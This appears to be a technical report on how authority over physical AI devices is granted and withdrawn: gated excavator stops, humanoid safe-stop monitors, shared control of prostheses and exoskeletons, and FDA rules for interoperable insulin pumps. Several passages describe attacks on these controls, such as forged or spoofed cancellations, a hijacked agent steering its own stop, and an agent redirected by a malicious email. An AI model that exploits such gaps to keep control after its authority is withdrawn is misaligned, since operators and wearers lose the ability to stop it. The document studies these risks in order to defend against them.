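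The reserve allows for movement between the points the software checked. For the motions in the study, ρ was between 5.5 and 6.6 degrees. The machine drifted by no more than 0.2 degrees between approval and start, but it drifted in all 52 delayed starts, so a gateway that required an exact match would have refused every one.

### A stop that keeps the load in the bucket

When the supervisor requests a stop, the software calculates a new motion that begins with the planned position, speed and acceleration at that moment and ends at rest. For a stop that lasts T seconds, each joint finishes at

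end position = u + vT/2 + aT²/12

where *u* is the joint's position when the stop begins, *v* its speed and *a* its acceleration. If the cab is turning at a steady 20 degrees per second and the stop lasts 2 seconds, it turns another 20 degrees. The software first tries a stop of half a second, then lengthens it in steps of 0.05 seconds, up to 8 seconds, until the motion stays within the machine's limits.

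If this formula alone would leave the bucket tipped open, the software changes the end position so that the bucket curls back to its normal angle for carrying soil. Once stopped, the machine holds that position. If the site reopens, the machine can't resume the old motion because that motion started from a different position. The software has to generate a new motion from rest and get a new lease for it.

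The listed checks on the stop cover the machine's own limits but not nearby people or obstacles. In the tests, the machine rotated up to 33 degrees further before it stopped. On a real site, a separate safety gate would have to confirm that nobody was standing in that arc.

### What the guarantee covers

Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove a limit on how long the system takes to respond. If the system records the loss of authority at time t_r, a stop is in place no later than

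t_r + Δ_m + δ_s

Here Δ_m is the longest interval between supervision checks, and δ_s is the longest time needed to calculate a stop and send it to the controller. If the supervisor checks every 10 milliseconds, Δ_m is 10 milliseconds, and a closed site can't go undetected for longer than that.

The proof assumes that attackers can't forge the authentication codes, that the clocks and sensors are accurate, and that commands can reach the actuators only through the gateway. It also assumes that the supervision checks run on time and that the search finds a stop that meets the machine's limits. The proof doesn't cover what happens if no such stop exists.

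The guarantee covers the time from when the system records the closure to when the machine begins to stop. It excludes any delay between the manager's decision or button press and that record, so if the message takes two seconds to cross a poor radio link, the excavator keeps working for those two seconds without violating the guarantee. It also excludes the time the machine takes to come to rest after it begins to stop.

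In the tests, calculating a stop took a median of 142 milliseconds, so the typical delay would be about 152 milliseconds. At 20 degrees per second, the cab would turn 3 degrees in that time, and a bucket 8 metres from its centre would travel about 42 centimetres. But the median can't be used as δ_s, because half the calculations took longer.

### Results with a loaded bucket

The researchers compared 14 versions of the gateway on 552 simulated attacks and 120 simulated legitimate requests. The complete system started no unauthorized movement and admitted all 120 legitimate requests. Only 504 of the attacks tested the gateway, because no version could have started an unauthorized movement in the other 48. Those 504 were 24 variations on each of 21 kinds of attack, so they are weaker evidence than 504 unrelated attacks would be.

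A single check is not enough, as the results for the other versions show. One version checked everything at approval, but at the start it checked only that the lease was genuine, unexpired and unused. It allowed 120 of the 504 unauthorized movements. A version that checked only whether the motion was physically possible allowed all of them.

The researchers then simulated four digging jobs with different soils and depths, using loads of about 1 to 1.7 tonnes. For each job, they closed the site at ten different times after the machine had started. The torque and settling times in the table come from closures while the loaded machine was swinging, before it began to dump. Torque is given as a share of the swing motor's nominal limit.

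| Response to the closure | Most soil dropped if the site closed before dumping | Most soil dropped if it closed during dumping | Peak torque | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without supervision | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze in place | 0 | 0.24 m³ | 102% | 6.3 s |
| Planned stop, bucket not curled | Not tested | 0.51 m³ | – | – |
| Planned stop, bucket curled | 0 | 0.33 m³ | 74% | 2.1 s |

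Supervision prevented all dumping in the closed site when the closure came early enough. A single extra check just before the bucket opened, like the pause in the robot-arm study, would probably have done the same, but the machine would have carried the load to the closed site first. Continuous supervision helps most clearly once the soil has started to fall.

Some of the soil was already in the air when the site closed, and no controller could have stopped it from falling. The machine that froze released at most 0.02 cubic metres while stopping, but up to 0.24 cubic metres landed in the closed site. The planned stop released up to 0.12 cubic metres because the bucket takes time to curl.

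Freezing kept more soil in the bucket but strained the machine. The controller commanded the cab to hold one angle while the momentum of a tonne of soil was still turning it. The cab overshot and then swung back by up to 25 degrees, and the motor ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. With the planned stop, the cab swung back by only 0.05 degrees.

The strain on the motor and the extra soil occur in different phases of the job, so a designer might use the planned stop while the cab is swinging and freeze the machine once it has begun to dump. The study didn't test this combination, and it reports no torque for freezing during a dump.

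All of this happened in a simulation in which the excavator stood still while the software calculated each stop. A real excavator would keep moving and dumping. If 1.23 cubic metres left the bucket evenly over three seconds, another 152 milliseconds would release about 0.06 cubic metres, and more if the soil fell in a lump. The calculated stop would also begin from a position the machine had already left. The software would need to predict where the machine will be when the calculation finishes, or always keep a recently calculated stop ready.

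### Three standard ways to stop

Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the three kinds of stop defined in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Removes power immediately |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop, then removes power |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop and keeps power on |

According to Schneider Electric, the choice of stop category should depend on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. A higher category number doesn't mean a better stop. Category 0 depends on the least equipment, since it works even if the software that controls the motors has failed. Category 1 needs the motors and brakes to keep working for a little longer. Category 2 lets the machine hold a load, but the motors can still cause movement if something goes wrong.

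The planned stop in the excavator study resembles a category 2 stop because the controller keeps holding the bucket in place afterwards, but that doesn't make it a certified safety function. Eide and Holt consider it an open question whether a system that withdraws authority needs the same reliability rating as a safety function.

The categories describe how a machine stops but not the reason for stopping it. An operator who cancels a delivery because the nurse no longer needs it can let the robot finish crossing a doorway, but one who sees someone under a falling load needs the fastest stop available. *Physical AI* states that a request to cancel a task "is not an emergency-stop mechanism". A device therefore needs separate controls for cancelling a task and for stopping in an emergency.

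### When a robot can no longer stop safely

A robot on two legs needs power to stay upright. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that its emergency stop has to be a movement that brings it into a stable standing position. Sometimes no such movement will work. For example, a running humanoid with both feet off the ground can't stop until it lands, and by then it may be falling.

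Researchers trained a program to predict whether a stop would succeed from a robot's current position. They used a humanoid that picked up an object, carried it and put it down. Walking was fairly safe to interrupt. Stopping was riskier while the robot was picking up or placing the object, because the stop raised its arms regardless of what was around them, so they could hit something.

The program can also trigger a stop before the robot reaches a position from which stopping would fail. On five unseen recordings from the real robot, it recognised 94% of the positions from which a stop would fail and 70% of those from which a stop would succeed. The correct answers came from simulating each stop, so these figures don't measure real stops. Because the program wrongly flagged 30% of the positions from which a stop would succeed, a robot that acted on every warning would often stop unnecessarily.

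In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to stop a humanoid robot, and two separate estimators of whether the stop would work. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings. Otherwise it makes its joints resist movement, which softens a fall it probably can't avoid. In simulation, the controller stopped the robot safely from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It was much less likely to succeed at speeds above 2 to 3 metres per second.

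Tests on a real robot triggered 30 stops during each of five motions, at the moment when stopping was hardest. Between one and three of the 30 stops failed on each of the three easiest motions, and 28 failed on the hardest. Testing at the hardest moment matters because a person or an attacker can withdraw permission at any time, and an average over ordinary movement would have hidden these failures.

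A weakness of the hardware figures is that the researchers hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred the falls from the estimates they were testing. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot may sometimes do better to continue briefly until it reaches a position where it can stop. Their system doesn't evaluate this option.

Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that existing standards don't cover the safety of humanoids and that a new one, ISO 25785-1, is under development. *Built for the Real World*, by the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, explains that the new standard will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively.

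### Safe states for different devices

The state a device should be left in depends on what is holding up the device, its load or its wearer. Cutting power to a fixed industrial arm is often acceptable because its base can't fall over, but Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* notes that keeping the motors on after a stop prevents the arm from sagging. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a manual page for ABB's industrial robots, describes a controlled stop in which the motors slow the arm and lose power after about a second.

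Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns developers that a four-legged robot drops if its motors lose power abruptly. The company's *E-Stop Service* can therefore either cut power immediately or have the robot try to stop and sit down first. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* describes another four-legged robot, whose emergency button makes all the joints resist movement and stop responding to commands. The document advises users to allow up to about a metre for a safety-related stop on flat ground, and more on a slope.

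A prosthetic knee has to support its wearer even halfway down a staircase. According to *Additional operating states (modes)*, from one knee's instruction manual, when the battery is nearly empty the knee beeps and vibrates, becomes hard to bend and easy to straighten, and only then switches off. The resistance to bending makes the knee less likely to buckle, although a stiff leg is harder to swing forward. A critical fault puts the knee into a separate safety mode.

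The manual covers batteries and faults rather than agents, but the same principle should apply when an agent loses permission to change the knee's settings. The agent's influence needs to end, but the wearer's ordinary walking mode should keep working because the wearer hasn't lost any permission.

Stopping an insulin pump can harm the wearer, even though the pump hardly moves. Wearers need insulin throughout the day, so their blood sugar rises if the pump stays off. If it continues with an excessive dose, their blood sugar can fall dangerously low. A sensible response to withdrawn permission might be to cancel any extra dose the agent had started and return to the rate the wearer's doctor had set. That rate could be wrong for someone who has just received too much insulin, so the choice needs medical evidence for the particular pump.

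| Device | Risk of switching off at once | Response that may be safer |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | The arm sags or drops its load | Slow down under power, then apply brakes |
| Four-legged robot | The robot drops | Stop, sit down, then cut power |
| Humanoid | The robot falls | Step into a stable stance, or soften the fall |
| Prosthetic knee | The knee buckles | Resist bending, or keep the wearer's normal mode |
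| Insulin pump | The wearer gets no insulin | End the agent's changes and return to a medically approved setting |

### Who controls the last part of the movement

Eide and Holt propose a sequence for devices that can't stop where they are. The device first loses its full authorization and switches to a restricted fallback mode. It slows down and does only as much of the task as it needs to reach a safe intermediate point, such as having a patient back in a supported position. It then signals for a qualified person to take over. If nobody responds in time, it makes a controlled stop. A collision or excessive force can still cut the power immediately at any stage.

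Moving to a safe point before stopping suits the patient transfer much better than an immediate stop does, but the agent shouldn't direct that movement. The operator may have withdrawn permission because an attacker had taken over the agent, and the attacker would then keep control until the movement ended. A local controller should instead complete the sequence from instructions that developers wrote and tested beforehand. The agent shouldn't be able to extend the sequence or choose the safe point.

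Attackers could also exploit the ability to withdraw permission. Eide and Holt warn that false readings sent to the monitoring system could force dangerous stops. Anyone able to cancel a permission could interrupt a patient transfer or make a running humanoid fall. A device should therefore authenticate a cancellation as carefully as a command, unless it comes from the physical emergency button.

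The proposal includes no test data and doesn't specify how long each step may take. A robot might need two seconds to put down a box and half a minute to return a patient to bed. Someone would have to measure these times for each task before an operator could know how quickly a withdrawn permission takes effect.

### What a hardware test would need to show

A convincing test of the excavator system would keep the machine moving while the software calculates the stop. The testers should time from when a person presses the button until the machine is still and the last soil has landed. The longest times matter more than the medians, and the testers would have to report the radio delay, detection, calculation and braking separately because a faster computer would shorten only some of these.

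Testers should withdraw permission at many points in the excavator's job, concentrating on the worst ones, such as the fastest part of the swing and the moment the bucket begins to open. Wet soil, sloping ground and cold hydraulic oil could change the result. For each condition, testers could compare the planned stop with freezing and with letting the movement finish, measuring the soil dropped, the strain on the machine and how close it came to people or obstacles. Cameras or instruments separate from the control system should record the outcome.

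The test also has to include failures of the safeguard itself. Researchers could cut the connection, crash the supervisor or delay its checks, then see whether the machine still reaches a safe state. They also need to test a case where the software can't find an acceptable stop. In the simulations it found one in all 56 attempts. Even with 56 independent attempts, the true failure rate could still have been about 5%, and the uncertainty is greater here because the attempts came from only four digging jobs.

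Finally, the testers should count unnecessary stops during normal work. The simulated supervisor caused none in 112 runs, but a real site has worse sensors and radio links than the simulation.

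## Sharing control of prostheses and exoskeletons

Someone wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame strapped to the limbs, is still inside it after it stops, whereas an excavator operator can stop the machine and climb out. A body-worn device also touches its wearer all the time, so it cannot rely on slowing down at a distance, which is largely how mobile robots protect people. It therefore needs strict limits on force, and its wearer needs a way to take back control at any moment.

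Refusing a command can also do harm. When a gate rejects a delivery robot's next move, the package arrives late, but rejecting the next command to a prosthetic hand leaves the wearer without the use of that hand, perhaps while holding a pan of hot oil. Losing power can do similar harm, so a prosthetic knee with an empty battery should resist bending instead of going limp.

Even a weak exoskeleton can interfere with its wearer's movements. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write control code for an exoskeleton that helps bend the elbows. They tested it on one healthy 20-year-old man. The device could apply at most 9 newton-metres of torque (turning force) to each elbow, about as much as a 3-kilogram weight held in the hand. With the first code from three of the five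 models, he couldn't finish three dumbbell curls because the device interfered when he tried to lower his arm. In other tests, it started helping before he had grasped the load or continued after he had dropped it.

A healthy young man may be able to overpower a device limited to 9 newton-metres, but someone with a weak arm, who has more use for the device, may not. The tests involved only elbows, so they provide no evidence about falls. A leg device could trip its wearer if it resisted bending just as they began a step.

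### Reading intent from muscles

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to detect the small electrical signals that muscles produce when they contract. Someone who has lost a hand usually still has forearm muscles that used to move the fingers. They can tense one group to close a prosthetic hand and another to open it.

In the simplest form of control, the hand closes at a fixed speed whenever the muscle signal passes a threshold. With proportional control, a stronger contraction makes the hand close faster or grip harder. *Dynamic Manipulation Skill Learning for Tactile Myoelectric Prosthetic Hands in Tool Handling* describes two later methods that can coordinate several joints. Pattern recognition matches the signals to a known gesture, such as a pinch, while regression turns them into a continuously changing command.

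Commercial prosthetic hands typically have only one or two electrodes, according to *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*. That is too few to select directly from many grips, so wearers have to learn unnatural commands, such as tensing opposing muscles at the same time. Wearers also get little sense of touch from the hand and often judge their grip by sight and sound.

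Sweat, changes in the skin and everyday movement can alter the signals that control a prosthetic hand, even when the wearer's intention hasn't changed (Galoustian, 2026, *FAU Engineers Prosthetic Hand That Learns, Adapts to Each User*). The signal threshold for moving the hand is therefore a compromise, because the hand may open when the wearer is only reaching for a shelf if the threshold is too low, and every grasp becomes tiring if it is too high.

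Galoustian reports that engineers at Florida Atlantic University used magnetic sensors in a sleeve made to fit each wearer. The system classified 19 gestures in tests with ten people, three of them amputees. Several participants exceeded 90% accuracy on multiple gestures, but only when the engineers matched the sensor layout to their muscles. Even at 95% accuracy, someone who made 200 hand movements a day would get about ten wrong ones.

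A camera can replace some of the wearer's signalling. *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that controls a prosthetic hand using a wrist-mounted camera, without muscle signals. The wearer moves the hand to an object, and the network closes the fingers. The researchers trained the network on simulated grasps, then ran 1,800 trials on a real prosthetic hand with 12 participants. Its grasps succeeded more than 90% of the time.

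The wearer's intent to let go is harder to infer from an image. Zaman, Shi and Jiang explain in *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026) that vision-based systems typically treat closeness to a surface as a sign that the wearer wants to release the object. A prosthetic hand controlled this way may put a cup down on a table but fail to release it when the wearer hands it to someone in mid-air.

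### A hand that senses objects as well as muscles

The University of Utah's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own* describes how researchers there combined muscle signals with sensors in the fingers of a commercial prosthetic hand. They fitted the hand with fingertips that measure pressure, detect nearby objects optically, and can register a falling cotton ball. A neural network uses the distance readings to position each finger separately so that the fingers form a stable grasp together.

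The wearer's muscles still influence the movement. In WBHM's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands*, Marshall Trout, who helped lead the study, says that a tiny twitch in a muscle that flexes the hand activates the machine's share of the control. The system then continuously combines the wearer's command with the network's. Without this combination, a wearer who wanted to open the hand and drop something would have to fight the machine's grip.

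Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2025), a press release about the study in *Nature Communications*, reports tests with nine people with intact limbs and four with amputations between the elbow and the wrist. Participants moved fragile objects such as eggs, picked up paper and drank from a mug. With shared control, they controlled their grip more precisely than when either the person or the machine had sole control. They also reported less mental effort and no increase in physical effort.

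Neither the press release nor the university's account gives success rates or effort scores, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. Four amputees are too few to represent prosthesis users in general, and Nature Asia notes that the method still needs long-term testing with a broader group. Trout says nearly half of all users abandon their prosthesis, often because of poor control and the mental effort it takes, so a lasting benefit would be valuable.

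### Blending two commands

The most common way to combine a person's command with a machine's is a weighted average, called blending:

u = αu_wearer + (1 − α)u_agent

Here u is the command sent to the motors, and α is the wearer's share of control, from 0 (full machine control) to 1 (full wearer control). u_agent can come from an AI agent or a simpler program.

Some designs fix how much control the person and the robot each have. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot that shares control equally with its operator. Other designs change the shares during the task. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) increases the robot's share as its estimate of what the person wants becomes more certain. The robot's share is capped at 0.8, so the person always keeps at least 0.2.

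Suppose a wearer picks up a paper cup and requests a grip of 2 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 200 grams. The agent mistakes the cup for a heavy glass and requests 10 N. If α is 0.5, the blended command is

u = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 N

The controller reduces the grip to the hand's fixed limit of 5 N, which is still two and a half times the force the wearer wanted.

A limit applied only after blending has another drawback when the wearer tries to loosen the grip. In this table, the agent keeps requesting 10 N, and a negative number means the wearer is trying to open the hand.

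| Wearer's command | Grip with a 5 N limit after blending | Grip if the agent's command is also limited to 5 N before blending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 N | 5 N | 3.5 N |
| 0 N | 5 N | 2.5 N |
| −2 N | 4 N | 1.5 N |

With only the final limit, the wearer can relax completely and the grip may still not loosen. Limiting the agent's command first lets the fingers respond to the wearer. The hand still needs the final limit because a misread muscle signal could make the wearer's command excessive.

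A guaranteed minimum share doesn't solve the problem on its own. If α is 0.2 and the wearer relaxes from 2 N to zero, the blended command drops from 8.4 N to 8 N. The final limit reduces both to 5 N, so the wearer notices no difference.

### When the average suits nobody

Averaging can give a bad result whether the wearer or the agent is right. Suppose a paper cup collapses above 3 N and a full glass slips below 8 N. Without the 5 N limit, the hand in the example would apply 6 N, which would crush the cup or let the glass slip.

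Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, argues that blending a person's command with a machine's can cause a collision even when each command is safe on its own. For example, if a wearer reaches around the left side of a hot kettle while the agent guides the arm around the right, the average of the two paths leads into the kettle. Trautman's examples are thought experiments about vehicles and mobile robots, but the geometry is the same for an arm. He proposes considering several possible paths for both the person and the machine, then choosing a compatible pair. This requires a good prediction of what the person will do, which is difficult to get from noisy muscle signals.

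Switching gives full control to either the wearer or the machine, so the hand carries out a command that one of them chose rather than an average of the two. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes it as a special case of blending, in which α is either 1 or 0. But choosing the wrong side has a greater effect than it does in blending. Trautman gives the example of an inattentive driver who looks up, panics and grabs the wheel of a self-driving car that had the situation under control. Someone who stumbles in a powered leg might also make a sudden movement that shouldn't give them full control of the motors.

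Changing the force gradually makes a handover less abrupt. At 10 N per second, a hand takes 0.3 seconds to loosen its grip from 5 N to 2 N. A designer can also give the person more control when their command and the machine's disagree. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a robot arm that people can control through a brain-computer interface. In that system, α rises when the two commands differ widely, so that the user can break away from the machine's command. This would work well for the paper cup, because the wearer can see that it is paper, but it might make a stumble worse.

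Zaman and colleagues' hybrid mode passes control from software to the wearer partway through a task. A neural network closes the hand around an object, and the software pauses the network once the fingertip sensors indicate a firm grip. The hand then opens only when the wearer makes a deliberate gesture, such as flapping an elbow. A motion sensor detects the gesture, so releasing an object doesn't depend on muscle signals or a camera.

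### A language model that chooses settings

The hands developed by Zaman, Shi and the Utah researchers use learned assistance, in which a network trained for one job turns sensor readings into finger movements. Such a network can misjudge an object, but it doesn't take instructions in words, so a malicious email can't redirect it. A general-purpose agent can adapt to tasks that nobody trained it for, such as carrying hot soup, but may follow misleading text.

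Language models also seem poorly suited to guiding fingers directly. In *Using Visual Language Models to Control Bionic Hands*, Karaali, Farag and colleagues (2025) showed eight models photographs of 34 common objects and asked how a prosthetic hand should grasp each one. The models named 82% to 97% of the objects correctly, but chose the correct one of two grasp types only 44% to 91% of the time. Their average errors in wrist rotation ranged from 13 to 48 degrees, and their average response times from 2.6 to 9.4 seconds. Newer models may do better, and the test didn't involve a prosthetic hand or a wearer. The researchers favour using the model's answer as a first guess that the wearer or a simple controller can correct. They prefer a hand that opens slightly too wide, because the wearer can continue closing it.

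Researchers at Tsinghua University gave a language model a suitably limited role in an exoskeleton for the shoulder and elbow. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-Aware Framework for Safe and Intent-Integrative Assistance in Upper-Limb Exoskeletons*, describe a task that goes through these stages:

1. The model reads a written description of the task and selects from functions that developers have already programmed.
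2. The exoskeleton enters transparent mode, in which it follows the arm with little resistance. The wearer chooses an object and grasps it with their own hand.
3. The wearer tenses a muscle to confirm a firm grip.
4. The exoskeleton helps to carry the object to a preset position, such as near the mouth or chest, using the model's settings.

The model can choose low or high stiffness and a speed limit of 30 or 70 degrees per second. High stiffness suits a dumbbell, and the lower speed limit suits a cup of hot liquid. A conventional controller calculates the movement and keeps it within the speed limit.

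The researchers tested how well three models chose settings for 195 household items. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, and with step-by-step reasoning it identified every dangerous item. Most of its mistakes came from being too cautious about speed, for example when moving a cereal box. Further training on 60 of the items made it 21% better at telling heavy objects from light ones. The improvement might be smaller for unfamiliar objects, since the training items came from the same set of 195.

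Three volunteers then used the exoskeleton with a water bottle, an apple and a dumbbell. At the joint that raises the arm forward, it assisted the movement with an average of 4.5 newton-metres for the dumbbell and 2.7 for the apple. With the bottle, it resisted the movement by an average of 2.0 newton-metres. Chen and colleagues attribute this to wearers deliberately slowing down to keep the bottle steady.

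A separate program compares the arm's position, speed and forces with those in normal use to look for signs of conflict between the wearer and the exoskeleton. When a wearer dropped the bottle, the program returned the exoskeleton to transparent mode so the wearer could pick the bottle up again. The researchers trained the program on data from only two healthy men and report no rates for missed conflicts or false alarms.

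Nothing checks whether the wearer has picked up the object in the description. The exoskeleton has no camera, so if the description mentions an apple and the wearer picks up hot soup, the model will probably choose the higher speed.

### An agent that writes the control code

Ma and colleagues gave language models more authority by letting agents write the program that sets how hard the motors push. The program runs up to 1,000 times a second, far too fast for a language model to keep up, so an agent could change the code only between trials, after reading measurements of muscle activity and the wearer's comments.

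Software tested the agent's code on prepared joint movements before anyone wore the device, and a person started and ended every trial. While the wearer moved, a separate program limited the torque and kept it from changing faster than 55 newton-metres per second, so it took at least 0.16 seconds to rise from zero to full strength. If the program detected a fault, such as a joint moving too far, it stopped using the agent's code and tried to set the torque to zero. That could leave the wearer suddenly holding the full weight of a heavy load.

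Each of the five models wrote code for three tasks: curling a dumbbell, lifting a 2-kilogram box onto a table and carrying a 17.5-kilogram bag of water. With the first versions of the code, the man completed the task in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and task. After one round of feedback, he completed it in all 15, but remained highly dissatisfied with the assistance in six of them.

Muscle activity was also a poor guide to whether the device was helping. After feedback, code from all five models reduced biceps activity during the water-bag task, including code from the three models he disliked. The improvement in completed tasks is weak evidence too, because he was the only participant and had more practice by the second round.

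The tests with dropped objects showed that a torque well within the limit can still be wrong for an empty hand. When the man dropped the water bag, the code written by GPT-6 Astra continued to assist him. The code received the angle and speed of his elbows, the time and its own previous command, but no measurement of whether he was holding anything.

General-purpose models have therefore had some control over a worn arm, but only in small, supervised tests. In one, the model chose between preset options, and in the other it wrote code that ran later within fixed limits. Neither study involved a leg or let a language model calculate motor commands while the wearer was moving.

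### How much help wearers want

Supporters of more assistance argue that wearers shouldn't have to think about every finger. People with two natural hands rarely consider how hard to squeeze a cup. The lower mental effort reported for the Utah hand supports this view. Assistance may also be the only practical option for someone whose muscle signals are too weak or inconsistent to control a hand well.

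Others worry more that wearers will lose the feeling of moving their own body. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), which examines extra robotic limbs worn on the body, cites research in which changing a robot's autonomy reduced people's sense of control even when performance improved. *A Review of Myoelectric Control for Prosthetic Hand Manipulation* reports that simple semi-autonomous control remains more popular than methods that combine human and machine control more closely.

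Zaman and colleagues had twelve people use a prosthetic hand in a manual mode, where a gesture controlled both grasp and release, in the hybrid mode and in a fully autonomous mode. Manual control was the most accurate, at 95%, but the hybrid and autonomous modes were the most popular for daily use, at 38%. Eleven of the twelve had intact limbs, so their preferences may not match those of people who depend on a prosthesis all day.

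Less help can be better, even for the same person and task. In the dumbbell test, Astra's first code reduced activity in the triceps, the muscle at the back of the upper arm, by 39%, but the man found the assistance abrupt and too strong. The revised code reduced triceps activity by only 21%, and he was satisfied with it. Both versions reduced biceps activity by about 33%.

A reasonable default would be for the machine to adjust the grip's shape and strength while the wearer decides when to start and when to let go. The wearer should be able to change this, since someone whose muscles tire during the day may want more help in the evening.

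### Permissions a wearer could grant separately

The scheme below illustrates how a wearer could give an agent partial access. It is not a clinical standard, and nobody has tested it.

| Permission | Consent | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Read data, such as muscle signals | The wearer chooses which data to share, with whom and for how long | The wearer can stop sharing, and the device still works |
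| Suggest settings | The wearer agrees to receive suggestions and accepts or rejects each one | The settings stay the same if the wearer does nothing |
| Change settings within clinical limits | A clinician sets the limits, and the wearer agrees to changes within them | One simple action restores the previous settings |
| Assist a movement | The wearer turns on assistance for a type of task, then starts each movement | Moving against the device or making a set gesture reduces the help smoothly |
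| Start a movement | The wearer confirms each movement just before it begins | A separate control brings the device to a safe state at any time |

Granting one permission shouldn't automatically grant those above it in the table. A wearer may want help with grip without letting an outside agent receive their muscle signals. The device can process those signals itself without sharing them.

Changes to settings should wait until the wearer is at rest, because a knee that stiffens mid-step could cause a fall. Ma and colleagues similarly changed code only between trials. The muscle contraction that starts a movement in Chen and colleagues' exoskeleton is a good example of confirmation. It takes little effort and covers a whole action, such as bringing a cup to the mouth, so the wearer doesn't have to approve each joint's movement.

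An override needs to work when the usual signals fail. For example, a gesture detected by a motion sensor can still work when sweat disrupts the muscle signals. A button is less useful to someone with two prosthetic hands. The override's effect also needs to be clear. In Zaman and colleagues' manual mode, the same gesture closes an open hand and opens a closed one, so an accidental elbow flap could make the hand drop a cup. A separate command that ends the agent's help but keeps the current grip would be safer.

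To assist a movement without starting one, a device must read the wearer's intent correctly. In Ma and colleagues' tests, some of the code started the lift before the man had grasped the water bag. A pressure sensor in a glove could help prevent this. The device would provide lifting force only while the sensor detected a load in the hand, and would reduce the force smoothly if the load disappeared.

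## Deciding who may connect an agent to a device

Someone with a prosthetic hand may want a particular AI agent to adjust the hand's grip, but the wearer's consent is not enough if the manufacturer lets only its own app send commands. Manufacturers want to approve every controller, owners and wearers want to choose their own, and regulators want evidence that each combination of controller and device is safe.

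A manufacturer can fairly argue that it has to answer for harm, including harm that starts in someone else's software. If a pump delivers too much insulin, the wearer's family will turn first to the pump's manufacturer. The manufacturer also knows how the pump behaves with a blocked tube or a weak battery, which an outside developer may not. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), a rule from the US medical-device regulator, recognises the risks that an outside controller's commands may conflict with the pump's own and that nobody may be able to trace a dosing error to its source. The manufacturer's argument is weaker when it also sells a controller, since keeping competitors out then helps its sales.

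Owners and wearers bear the harm when a device lacks a function they need, as well as when a function is faulty. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with diabetes and their families built systems that adjusted insulin automatically years before any company sold one. If they had waited for a manufacturer's permission, they would have spent those years adjusting their insulin by hand.

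Regulators worry that parts that work well separately may work badly together or in untested conditions. *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes* compares two user-built dosing programs, AndroidAPS and Loop, in pigs whose meals nobody entered into the software. The pigs' blood sugar was in the target range 58% of the time with AndroidAPS (90% overnight) and 35% with Loop (22% overnight). Loop users normally enter their meals, so the result doesn't show that Loop is unsafe for them, but someone who stopped entering meals could get much worse control from the same equipment.

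### Insulin systems assembled from separate parts

Insulin delivery is a useful precedent because it has official rules for outside controllers and a long record of people using them without approval. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An automated system for delivering it has three parts, which the FDA regulates separately so that they can come from different companies.

| Part | FDA's name for the category | Job |
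|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitoring system | Measures sugar levels |
| Dosing software | Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Calculates doses and commands the pump |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled infusion pump | Delivers the doses |

Tandem Diabetes Care requested the pump category in 2018 and the software category in 2019, and FDA granted each request within five months. In 2022, FDA added the requirements for pumps, software and glucose monitors to federal regulations through the pump rule, *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) and *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). All three categories belong to class II, the middle of three risk classes, so a later manufacturer can take a shorter route to market by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to an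 existing one and meets the category's requirements.

The pump must authenticate a controller when the two connect, a step called pairing, and they must exchange data securely and accurately. The pump must also report its state, including its battery level, remaining insulin and any faults. Without this information, dosing software might keep requesting doses from an empty pump and counting them as delivered.

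FDA's pump rule sets no maximum dose. A single maximum would be too high for some wearers or too low for others, since a normal adult dose could be dangerous for a small child. A limit that suits one wearer has to come from the settings. The manufacturer must state the smallest and largest doses the pump can deliver, and ensure that the pump keeps operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. The manufacturer must also report how closely the delivered doses match the amounts ordered. FDA suggests reporting how many test doses fell within about 5% of the amount ordered and how many exceeded 250% of it.

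Both the pump and the dosing software must log commands, confirmations, faults, alarms and lost connections, and the pump must also log every delivery. Investigators can then compare the doses the software commanded with those the wearer received.

Treatment has to remain safe if the link fails, for example by having the pump return to a preprogrammed rate. According to an FDA summary copied by Innolitics, if the Omnipod 5 insulin system goes 20 minutes without a sensor reading, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed background insulin until readings resume. Insulin acts slowly, so a pump can wait much longer than a delivery cart that stops after 100 milliseconds without a command.

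Dosing software must meet further requirements because it calculates how much insulin to give. Its manufacturer must provide clinical data from realistic use by its intended users, and a plan for training them. The software may command only pumps cleared in the pump category and use only sensors cleared in the sensor category, unless FDA accepts an alternative. The label must name the compatible devices and the specific configurations.

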